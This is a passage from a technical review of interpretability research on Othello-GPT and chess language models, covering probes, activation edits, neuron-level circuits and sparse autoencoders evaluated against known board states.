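| Network | Piece removed: no edit | Piece removed: edited | True board: no edit | True board: edited |
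|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 99.8 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 85.4 |

The last column shows that the edited networks sometimes moved another piece onto C2, which is legal only if the pawn has gone. This suggests that the edit did more than discourage moves from C2. Discouraging those moves could explain the other figures, since most of the remaining moves would be legal without the pawn, whether or not the network represented C2 as empty.

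Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, give an example that avoids the problem. After White's pawn goes to E4 and Black's to D5, their 12-layer chess network put 75.8% of its probability on capturing the black pawn. They edited the activations so that Black's pawn stood on E5, blocking White's. The network then put 76% on moving White's D2 pawn and almost none on moving the E4 pawn. They had edited only black pawns, but the network changed which white piece it moved, as the rules require.

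In their main experiment, Davis and colleagues edited the network's activations to remove a piece in nearly 500,000 cases, then measured the total probability the network gave to continuations that were legal without that piece. This was 0.410 with no edit and 0.888 with the edit. A random vector of equal length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's direction. They also tried adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the game, scaled to the same length. This mostly disrupted the network, which put only 0.620 of its probability on continuations that were legal on the later board. Directions built from sparse autoencoders did barely better than no edit.

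Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of how good the players are. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the resulting vector to the network's activations while it played Stockfish, a chess engine, at its lowest level. With a draw counted as half a win, the 16-layer network's score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector cut the score to 11.9%.

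A fall in playing strength is weak evidence, because almost any damage to the network would cause one, although Karvonen did check that over 98% of moves remained legal. Improvements are better evidence, and the largest came in games that began with 20 random moves. In those games, the vector raised the 16-layer network's score from 16.7% to 43.2% and the 8-layer network's from 15.7% to 31.3%. Karvonen's explanation is that random openings resemble weak play, so the network predicts weak moves to follow. His skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network could evidently play better than it did after these openings, and the vector restored part of that ability.

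### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that moving the activations in a certain direction changes the output as predicted, but not how the network computed the board or whether it relies only on the board to find legal moves. A second mechanism could contribute in ordinary play, and a strong edit repeated at every layer could override it. Nanda and colleagues found signs of such a mechanism late in games.

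Strong edits may also push the network into states it never enters in normal use. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing all eight layers "may over-intervene". Davis and colleagues got nonsense from their network at about ten times their usual edit strength. When Karvonen edited only the first layer of his 8-layer network, 7.7% of moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 41% with no edit.

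Damage is a poor explanation for the successes, however, because a network in disarray would not pick out the legal moves of a board it had never been given. Several edits also worked at a single layer. One at the fifth layer of Karvonen's smaller network achieved 85.5%, compared with 90.4% for edits at several layers. The random vectors used by Davis and colleagues are less reassuring than they seem, because a random vector in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given board direction. Testing one therefore reveals little about the effect of large pushes along directions that matter. A strong edit may also get the right answer through connections that are normally inactive. For a board that can arise in play, experimenters could avoid this problem by copying activations from a real game that led to it.

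Edits also spill over onto other squares. If w is the direction for the edited square and v the direction for another, the edit changes the second square's score by

v·(x + αw) − v·x = α(v·w),

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Baldwin found that neighbouring squares have similar directions, and gives an example where this matters. He flipped A1, which should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the probe showed that B2 had flipped too, and the network wrongly gave a low probability to B4. Karvonen saw a similar effect in chess, where removing one pawn blurred the probe's readings of the others.

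To avoid these side effects, Baldwin tried replacing the whole board at once. He inverted the probe's matrix as nearly as possible to calculate the activations that would produce the probe readings for a board from a different game. He then overwrote the entire residual stream at the latest move with those activations. This destroys anything the probe does not capture, but the network still largely separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Over roughly 28,000 trials, the method worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate after layer 6.

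Baldwin also failed to cleanly edit a network's preference for one corner of the board. He trained the network on games in which each player favoured a corner, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time, and a probe identified the corner with 99% accuracy. When he tried to switch the preference, he could at most make a move near the new corner the network's top choice, and the network still ranked the old favourite above the other legal moves. Stronger edits made legal and illegal moves about equally likely. A probe on a network trained without this bias also identified the corner, with 93% accuracy, because players leave discs where they prefer to play. The network's representation of the preference was probably entangled with its representation of the board, and the edit immediately disturbed the board state that a probe read from the network.

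A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary regression probes with ridge probes, which penalise large weights. In a test based on a hidden Markov model, a simple random process with unseen states, the ordinary probe's error on new data was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's. Yet adding the ordinary probe's direction to the activations had almost no effect on the output, while adding the ridge probe's direction mostly worked as intended. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by how well the resulting edits worked, so probe scores alone would not have shown which probe to trust.

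### One network, two sets of rules

Othello-GPT learned one game. With the altered rules of MetaOthello, Chawla and colleagues could study how a network copes with two.

| Game | Starting discs | Legal move | Effect on flanked discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Centre | Must flank opposing discs | All flip |
| NoMidFlip | Centre | Must flank opposing discs | Only the two outermost flip |
| DelFlank | Spread out | Must be next to one of the player's own discs | All disappear |
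| Iago | Centre | Must flank opposing discs | All flip |

Iago is Classic with scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square now refers to another. Chawla and colleagues trained some networks on one game and others on equal mixtures of two, with 20 million sequences from each. Nothing in the input names the game. The best prediction weights each game by its probability given the moves so far. If Classic and NoMidFlip are equally likely and allow four and five moves respectively, a move that is legal in both should get

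0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.225,

and one that is legal only in Classic should get 0.125. All the networks came close to the best possible predictions.

Chawla and colleagues trained a separate board probe for each game in the mixed networks. The Classic and NoMidFlip directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers, and the Classic and DelFlank directions about 0.67. Editing the board of one game with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, and they conclude that the games share a board representation. The evidence is strong for NoMidFlip but less clear for DelFlank, because a direction with a similarity of 0.67 still moves the matching probe's score two-thirds as far as the matching direction would. That may be enough for the edit to work when it is large and applied to all eight layers.

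For Classic and Iago, the raw similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.03, no better than chance. Chawla and colleagues then found the rotation that best aligned the two sets at each layer, which raised the similarity to 0.98. The baseline for comparison is 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to align even shuffled directions that well. They also tested a single rotation for all layers, fitted to activations from matched games. They gave the network new Classic sequences, rotated the activations after one layer, and scored its predictions as Iago moves. Rotating after any of the first seven layers made the predictions nearly perfect. When they rotated after the eighth, there were no later layers to process the result, and the predictions grew worse as games went on. Because this test used new sequences, it is stronger evidence than the 0.98 similarity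 that the network represents both games in the same way.

Even if the games share a board, the network needs some way to apply the right rules. Classic and NoMidFlip begin to differ when a move flanks three or more discs in a line, and even then the sequence of moves may remain legal in both. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between them to a small circuit in the middle of the network. The MLP neurons of layer 4 write a signal about the squares where the two games differ. Its average strength was 2.16 on those squares and close to zero elsewhere. One attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on, and that layer's MLP neurons process it further. Ablating that head reduced the network's internal evidence for the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the layer.

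They also steered the circuit on sequences that fitted both games. Before steering, Classic's moves received 0.48 of the probability on moves legal in only one game. Steering towards NoMidFlip cut this share to 0.01, but steering towards Classic raised it only to 0.68. Steering the runner-up head instead had no effect. Ablating the circuit raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, though still only to 0.0115. Chawla and colleagues think the total is small because the choice of game matters in few positions. Other components might also help make the choice, and the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

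Classic and DelFlank diverge much faster. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Classic games after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the mixed network longer sequences that were legal in both, a probe after layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering at layer 5, which had worked for NoMidFlip, had no effect. Steering at layer 2 or 3 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank, and an edit at layer 2 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe to 77%. The network had apparently selected Classic in its early layers and no longer represented the DelFlank board accurately. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so it is unclear whether another training run would put these choices in the same layers.

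## Tracing how Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves

Researchers have studied how Othello-GPT computes the board from a list of moves, and the legal moves from the board, by tracing the contributions of individual attention heads and MLP neurons. They number the layers from 0 to 7, so head 0.2 is in the first layer and neuron L1N421 is in the second. They name each square with a letter for its row and a number for its column, with columns numbered from 0.

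### Recording which squares are empty

The best-understood part of the computation is also the easiest. Once someone plays on a square it stays occupied, so the network only has to record which moves appear in its input. Nanda and colleagues traced this record to the attention heads of layer 0. Each move m enters the network as a vector, Emb(m). A head multiplies that vector by two grids of weights, V and O, and adds the result to the residual stream at later positions:

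played(m) = Emb(m) V O.

If the heads record that someone has played m, this vector should point away from the probe's direction for "m is empty". It did, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. The accuracy of a probe for empty squares also supports this. Before the heads act, when the stream at each position holds only the latest move and its place in the sequence, the probe was 76.8% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 98.9% after the heads of layer 0, before that layer's neurons.

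Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager, whose 2024 work Singh and colleagues later extended, traced the route in more detail in *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*. They describe one mechanism for the latest move and another for older ones. Layer 0 has a neuron for each playable square that fires only when that square is the latest move. For B3 this neuron is L0N1442, and the embedding alone makes it fire. One move later, head 0.2 carries the information that B3 is occupied, and two moves later head 0.3 does. Other heads have attention patterns that would suit still older moves, but Lin and colleagues did not trace those cases or check whether the network relies on this route alone. The dedicated neurons are a little puzzling because the embedding already identifies the latest move, but the network may have capacity to spare.

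### Copying colours from earlier moves

Colours are harder to compute because a disc can flip many times. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some heads attend only to moves an even number of steps back and others only to those an odd number back, so each head follows one player. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) found that most heads do this. Their attention also hardly depends on the game. Over 200 games, the attention a head paid to a given position had an average variance of only 0.0007 and usually declined with distance. In effect, most heads take a weighted sum of earlier positions with nearly fixed weights.

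This division suits the mine/yours/empty encoding. Let s(t) be +1 if a disc is mine after move t and −1 if it is yours. The player about to move changes every turn, so as long as the disc does not flip,

s(t − k) = (−1)ᵏ s(t).

A head that averaged the labels from all earlier positions would mostly cancel them out. A head can avoid this by attending only to positions an even number of moves back and copying the label unchanged, or only to positions an odd number of moves back and reversing the label's sign.

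The input does not mark forfeited turns, so counting steps gives the wrong player after one. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% after a pass. The error rate is about 22 times as high after a pass but still low, so the network must detect most passes. Nearly fixed attention patterns can't explain how it does this.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate flipped squares from all others. Few squares flip on any one move, so they scored it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of squares the probe marks as flipped that really flipped) with recall R (the share of flipped squares that it marks):

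F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The score rose from 0.75 in the earliest layer to 0.97 in a later one. The researchers then picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. If later computation uses that direction, the network should predict the legal moves of a board on which the disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a real but partial effect. About 29% of the error remained, compared with about 4% when they flipped a disc with the "mine" and "yours" directions.

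Maar proposed that the heads use these flips to carry colours forward. In his account, each head copies each square's colour from earlier positions, with more weight on positions where that square flipped and less on positions far back. The result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip.

His worked example concerns D3 at position 19 of one game. After layer 0, the probe read D3 as white, although it had flipped to black at position 16. The heads of layer 1 drew mainly on position 16 and changed the reading to black, which was D3's colour before the latest move. That move had flipped D3 back to white, and the neurons of layer 1, chiefly L1N1411, then updated the reading by writing "flipped" and "yours".

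To measure how much of the heads' behaviour this explains, Maar reduced the residual stream to its average and the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". He passed this reduced version through the attention layers and compared the probe's readings with those from the real attention output. Over 64,000 games, the two agreed on 81.8% of non-empty squares, compared with 50% for random guessing between two colours. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square. With the "flipped" direction alone, overall agreement was 76.8%. These percentages measure agreement with the heads' real output, which may itself be wrong about the board. Maar calls his account a rough approximation and notes that he forgot to include the direction for a newly placed disc.

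Copying of this kind is useful only if earlier positions hold useful information. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one. In myopic training, errors in later predictions do not adjust what the network computes at earlier positions, so the network is not trained to store results there for later use. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network. However, that network also trained less stably and never predicted moves as well, which might be enough to explain the difference. Both networks had six layers and were smaller than Othello-GPT.

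### A neuron that applies a local rule

Attention heads can carry forward the colours discs had earlier, but other components have to work out which discs the latest move flipped. In *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, Lin and colleagues looked for a case in which the probe's output changed sharply between layers, and found one at an early move in their first test game. The probe's output for C4 was ambiguous after layer 0 and correctly "yours" after layer 1.

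A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so one can read its effect by comparing that vector with the probe's directions. The largest contribution to the change came from L1N421, which appears to apply this rule:

If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The guess is sensible because A4 lies on the edge, where a move can capture in five directions, including down the column. If the move did capture B4 and C4, those discs now belong to the player who has just moved, and D4 may be that player's disc at the far end of the line. But the neuron responds only to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not to who owned them, so it also fires when the capture ran along the edge or a diagonal. Lin and colleagues compared the neuron's activity with the true board in 50 games.

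| Board after a move to A4 | Games | L1N421 | Push on the board representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both yours | 37 | Fires | Correct |
| B4 or C4 empty | 6 | Silent | None |
| B4 or C4 mine | 7 | Fires | Wrong for at least one square |

When the neuron fired, it was right about both squares in 37 of 44 games (84%). After most of the misfires, the probe's reading became correct at a later layer. In one game, the probe read B4 and C4 as "yours" after layer 2, gave no clear reading after layer 3 and correctly read "mine" after layer 4.

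L1N421 does not fire when B4 is empty because another neuron, L0N377, inhibits it. A move to A4 pushes L0N377 to fire. If B4 was played earlier, three attention heads (0.1, 0.4 and 0.5) send L0N377 a large negative signal from that move's position, which switches it off and allows L1N421 to fire. In the 50 games, L0N377 fired in exactly the five where A4 came before B4. In the sixth case where L1N421 did not fire, C4 was the empty square, and Lin and colleagues did not trace how the network detects that.

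Even in the example that led to its discovery, the rule explains only part of what happened. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change in the reading of C4, and about 60% of its own activation came from the signal that A4 was the latest move:

0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22,

which is why the note puts the rule's share at 20–25%. Two further neurons with similar effects on the same column supplied another 30% of the layer's contribution.

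Cao and colleagues describe this finding as a circuit for the flanking rule, but that overstates it, because a rule that never looks at colours cannot tell whether a move has flanked anything. Nor can the rules for other squares be obtained by shifting this one across the board. Lin and colleagues conjecture that the network settles the colours by adding up many such rules, each local and sometimes wrong. They also saw the probe's reading of individual squares rise and fall repeatedly over the early layers, as expected if such rules were competing.

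### From the board to the legal moves

The second half of the computation is easier to match with the rules of Othello. Some neurons respond to the kind of line that makes a move legal: an empty square, one or more opposing discs, then one of the player's own. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a researcher's blog post, gives the example of neuron L5N415, whose input weights match "F2 is empty, F3 is yours and F4 is mine" and whose output raises the score of a move to F2.

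Lin and colleagues searched for these neurons systematically. They counted a neuron as active when its activation exceeded a threshold, and tested whether it was active exactly when the board contained at least one of a set of lines that all make the same move legal. Over 60,000 positions, 610 neurons met this test with an F1 score above 0.99. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of the 1,036 possible lines at that standard. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the F1 threshold was lowered to 0.9 and a neuron's lines no longer had to support the same move.

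The total can be checked by counting the lines that start on each square. If d squares lie beyond a given square in some direction, the run of opposing discs can have any length from 1 to d − 1, which gives d − 1 lines. A corner has three directions with d = 7, so it has 3 × 6 = 18 lines. The sum over all 64 squares is 1,036. But 76 of those lines start on the four central squares, which are never empty. Without them there are 960 lines, and the coverage at the stricter standard would be about 81%.

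When Lin and colleagues ablated these neurons, the effect was much smaller than the near-perfect scores might suggest. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the associated move changed by −1.5% on average, compared with 0.03% for other squares. This specificity supports their interpretation of the neurons, but the small effect suggests that other components perform much of the same function. Also, if a move is legal along two lines, the model can still predict it after losing the neuron that detects one of them.

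In layer 7, ablating the matching neurons had the opposite effect, raising the probability of the move by 15% on average, so those neurons suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect they do this because every legal move is equally likely in the training data. Without this adjustment, a move supported by three lines could score higher than a move supported by one.

The last layer is also odd in that much of what its neurons need reaches them through attention. This would be unexpected if each position simply refined its own board and then read the legal moves from it. Maar replaced most of the input to these neurons, keeping only the output of layer 0 and of the last layer's own attention heads, which still read the full residual stream. The top move was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, up from 0.007%. The F1 score for the whole set of legal moves fell more noticeably, from 0.993 to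 0.961.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to the activation of each MLP neuron over 6,000 games. The inputs were the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped, and each tree was at most four tests deep. Every path that ends in a high activation becomes one clause of a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine", and the neuron's full description joins its clauses with "or".

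In layer 5, the trees reached an R² (the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for) above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Layers 5 and 6 had the most neurons above this threshold, and the trees did better than a sparse linear formula or an older rule-learning program. A move that captures four discs depends on six squares, so no single path, limited to four questions, can check the whole line.

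Singh and colleagues tested whether the well-described neurons matter and whether the trees capture the part of their behaviour that matters, since a good fit shows neither. They replaced the neurons with the outputs of their trees, across several layers at once. Accuracy stayed high, and the predicted probabilities changed little. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their averages, accuracy fell sharply, above all in layers 5 and 6. So the trees preserve most of what these neurons contribute. However, the test left the other neurons and all the attention heads unchanged, and it excluded layer 7, which simple rules describe badly.

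A second experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two lines of three squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which makes a move there legal. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. They zeroed the neurons whose trees matched the target line, and tested the network on positions with only the target line and positions with only the control line. If the trees are right, performance should drop much more on the positions with the target line. Results were worse for the 12 squares around the centre, so the paper also gives figures without them.

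| Effect of zeroing the neurons | Target line, 60 squares | Control line, 60 squares | Target line, 48 squares | Control line, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average fall in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
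| Below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Only the last two rows reach the roughly 5–10 fold stronger effect on the target that Singh and colleagues report in their abstract, and only when the squares near the centre are excluded. The average probability fell just twice as far for the target as for the control. The absolute numbers are more informative than the ratios. Even with the central squares excluded, zeroing every neuron that the trees had matched to a line nearly eliminated the move in fewer than 8% of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons do what their trees describe, but that the network also predicts the same moves in other ways that their analysis misses.

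One candidate is a second copy of the board, stored along other directions. They looked for one by removing the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and training a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they take to show that the linear board representation is unique. The 33% is strange, since a probe that always answered "empty" should do better on ordinary positions, but the result gives no sign of a second linear copy at that layer. That would leave shortcuts that do not use a full board representation.

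### Legal moves before a complete board

Such shortcuts seem to exist late in the game. Nanda and colleagues reasoned that if the network reads its moves from the board, it should finish computing the board before it computes the moves. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the logit lens ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were sometimes ranked correctly at an earlier layer than the full board could be read, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

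The comparison sets a strict standard for the board, because one wrong square counts as failure even if it affects no move. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated it with two looser standards, one requiring 90% of the squares to be correct and the other requiring only the squares that make each legal move legal. In many positions late in the game, the network still computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board.

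A simpler method might well work at that stage. Few squares are still empty, and most of them border many discs, so an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that fire according to the move number, regardless of which moves were played, and these would help with such guesses. Corners, for instance, cannot be legal in the first few moves but often are later.

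Yet the network still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited its board representation in 1,000 positions after move 30, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112, nearly as low as over whole games. They suggest that several circuits contribute to the prediction, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers correct using the board. Their logit lens results fit the idea of gradual correction. The top-ranked move was illegal in 21.5% of positions at the earliest point they measured, in 7.9% halfway through the network and in 0.1% at the end.

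Probes also lose accuracy late in the game, so the network may compute the board less accurately because shortcuts are enough, or it may have learned shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the board. Any shortcuts do not fully compensate for the less accurate board. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability on illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### The dispute over local rules

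Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT combines many independent local rules and has no compact procedure for computing the board. They do not claim to have ruled out a compact procedure that runs alongside the rules. L1N421, the pattern neurons and the decision trees all support the local-rules explanation to some extent, but there is much less evidence for the half of the computation that turns moves into a board. That evidence is mainly one neuron and the fluctuating probe readings.

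Maar tested a version of the idea on that half, and it failed. He had seen neurons such as L1N1411, which responds when a move on H7, G6 or F5 captures a diagonal run of discs ending at C2. So he defined exact flipping rules, each specified by the disc that closes the line, the direction of the line and the number of discs captured. He assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each position, he worked out which rules applied, kept only the neurons assigned to them and set all the others to their average activations.

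If the rules were enough, the "flipped" readings should have changed from layer to layer much as they do in the intact network. They came no closer to this than when Maar set every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as matching that the test removed few of them. Maar regards this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons apply interpretable rules. He notes that he tried only a narrow set of rules, could have used a stricter criterion for assigning neurons, and may have a bug in his code, since he checked only one example thoroughly. The method worked in that example, which involved L1N1411.

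The failure is stronger evidence against exact rules than against approximate ones. L1N421 does not apply a flipping rule of Maar's kind, because it ignores who owns the discs. If the network depends on many inaccurate rules whose errors cancel, then keeping the few neurons that match and silencing the rest also removes the corrections. But the more the conjecture relies on neurons that are individually unreliable and jointly correct, the harder it is to say what result would count against it.

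The two sides may also be describing different components. Maar's copying account concerns attention heads, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for neurons don't cover it. A network could use one general mechanism to carry colours forward and thousands of special-case rules to adjust them.

### Why a step-by-step program may not fit

A person following a written game updates the board after each move. In the discussion of Lin and colleagues' work, one commenter argued that a transformer cannot do this. Layer by layer, each position can read only what earlier positions computed in the layers below. Suppose that the board after move t is finished in layer d. The position for move t + 1 cannot read it until layer d + 1, so a board computed from it is ready in that layer at the earliest. After n more moves, the board is ready no earlier than layer

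d + n.

With eight layers, the chain of move-by-move updates can cover at most seven further moves, but a game can last 60. Nanda and colleagues likewise note that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves. A recurrent network, such as the main Sokoban agent, does not face this limit because it can pass its state from one step to the next.

A component that calculated flips exactly would need the colours of the squares before the move. Those depend on earlier flips, and hence on the component's own earlier outputs, which are not available in time. The early layers therefore have to use whatever information is available. L1N421 uses whether squares are occupied, which is already available after the heads of layer 0. The copying that Maar describes draws on unfinished board representations at earlier positions, and the neurons then revise the result.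 Maar also found that in each layer the probe is very accurate up to some point in the game and then becomes less accurate, as one would expect if each layer can resolve only a limited amount of the game's history.

This argument rules out one procedure, in which each finished board feeds into the next, but leaves open others that handle many moves at once. It therefore does not prove that Othello-GPT uses a collection of unrelated rules. The commenter could not think of a workable alternative but did not claim that there was none. Another commenter pointed out that parallel computation can make an orderly method look like a jumble. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of many separate logical operations. A short description generates them all, but nobody who examined them one at a time would see the procedure for addition. The rules in Othello-GPT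 might have a short description too. L1N421's rule does not carry over to other squares, which counts against this possibility, but it is only one rule.

Lin and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, rebuilding the network by hand from the rules researchers find and checking whether it still plays legally. The tree replacements of Singh and colleagues cover part of this rebuild, mostly the step that computes moves from the board. A full rebuild would also need rules for the remaining neurons and an exact account of what the attention heads copy.

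## Sparse dictionaries checked against known boards

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so researchers have used Othello and chess to test how much of the true board those features capture.

### What the training rewards

An autoencoder for Othello-GPT takes a residual stream vector x, which has 512 numbers, and approximates it as a sum of learned vectors,

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b.

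Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature and has length one. The activation fᵢ is a weighted sum of x plus a constant, with negative results replaced by zero. The dictionary is usually much larger than the vector. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used 4,096 and 8,192 features. Training minimises the average of

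loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

This penalty can favour one combined feature over several separate ones. Suppose two squares often hold my discs at the same time, and the network stores these two facts at unit strength along perpendicular directions. Two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing midway between them produces the same vector with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of √2, or about 1.41. For a run of five squares, the penalties are 5 for separate features and √5, or about 2.24, for a combined one. In a discussion of Othello-GPT, Bloom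 made the general point that an autoencoder may learn "A and B" and "A and some alternative to B" in place of A, even if the network represents A on its own.

### Nine features out of 180

In 2024, researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find the board state in Othello-GPT. They counted a fact such as "E5 is mine" as found if a single feature had an AUROC above 0.9 for it. AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active in a random position where the fact is true than in a random one where it is false, so guessing scores 0.5. Each of the 64 squares has three possible contents, which makes 192 facts, but the researchers' own linear probes missed the threshold for the 12 facts about the four central squares. The autoencoder found nine of the remaining 180.

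All nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones, which is the easy part of reading the board. The best feature for identifying a disc's owner scored 0.86, and it was for a corner square, where discs never flip. The best score away from the corners was 0.83.

The experiment had weaknesses. The team trained their own copy of Othello-GPT on 640,000 games, and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original. The autoencoder had only 1,024 features, used the same weights for encoding and decoding, and left 17% of the variation in the activations unexplained. When the team followed readers' suggestions to separate those weights and try earlier layers, the count rose to 33. The poor copy is probably not the main explanation, though, because a second group reported very similar results from the original Othello-GPT with several dictionary sizes and penalties.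 That group did not write up its results.

The team retrained the autoencoder ten times from different random starting points, and it kept finding the squares around the centre and in the corners. They suspected that the central squares matter more because players can use them from the first moves, but did not test this. Some of the other features had meanings that were not on the list. One was active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and responded more weakly when E2 to E6 were. A single combined feature represents such a run more sparsely than five separate ones.

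### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure that also counted such combinations. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two networks with the same architecture, Othello-GPT and a chess language model, using residual stream activations after the sixth layer. Their list of facts covered every type of piece on every square, which came to 768 facts in chess and 128 in Othello. For Othello, they labeled pieces "mine" or "yours" and did not score empty squares.

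Their first score, *coverage*, treats each feature as a yes-or-no detector that fires when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For every fact g they take the feature with the best F1 score (the combination of precision and recall introduced earlier), then average over all the facts:

coverage = average over g of (best F1 of any single feature for g).

The second score, *board reconstruction*, measures how well the features together predict the board. On 1,000 games, the researchers record which facts each feature detects with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a fact is true whenever any feature that detects it is active, and compute the F1 score of the whole predicted board.

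Consider a feature that fires only when White has a pawn on E4 and a knight on F3, and suppose this describes a quarter of the positions with a pawn on E4. As a detector of the pawn, it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Four such features that between them cover every case would reconstruct the pawn perfectly, yet coverage would still be 0.4. The best results were:

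| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(An appendix gives lower scores for chess, 0.41 and 0.67, and does not explain the difference.)

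Most of the Othello board can therefore be recovered from features learned without labels, even though few of them represent a single square. The reconstruction score is more convincing than coverage. Each player's discs cover about a quarter of the Othello board on average, so a feature that was always active would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.26 and an F1 of about 0.4. Compared with that, coverage of 0.52 is modest. An always-active feature can't raise the reconstruction score, because its precision is far below 95%.

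For chess, the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares from the scores. Most pieces are still on those squares early in a game, so a detector can do well just by tracking how far the game has gone. An autoencoder applied to the first layer, where probes find very little of the board, scored 0.52 for board reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

The researchers also tested facts that matter for choosing a move, such as whether there is a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) or a pinned piece (one that cannot move without exposing its king).

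| Fact about the player to move | Linear probe (F1) | Autoencoder coverage, trained | Autoencoder coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A pin is on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

An autoencoder trained on the trained network detects "can give check" barely better than one trained on a network with random weights, although the probe shows that the trained network represents this fact well. For forks and pins, even the probes do poorly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the network does not represent them linearly, in which case the autoencoder had no clean direction to find.

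### Changing the penalty

The sparsity penalty adds up activations, although what researchers want to limit is the number of active features. That number gives training no gradient to follow. The substitute also has a side effect known as shrinkage, in which the autoencoder underestimates the activations it does use. Karvonen and colleagues proposed *p-annealing*, which replaces the penalty with

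λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … + fₘᵖ)

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. One feature with an activation of 4 and four features with an activation of 1 cost the same at p = 1. At p = 0.2, the single feature costs 4⁰·² ≈ 1.32 and the four still cost 4, so the autoencoder has a stronger reason to use few features. Starting at a low p would make training likely to get stuck in a poor solution, and the method avoids this by beginning with the easier problem. It also readjusts λ as p falls so that the overall pressure stays about the same.

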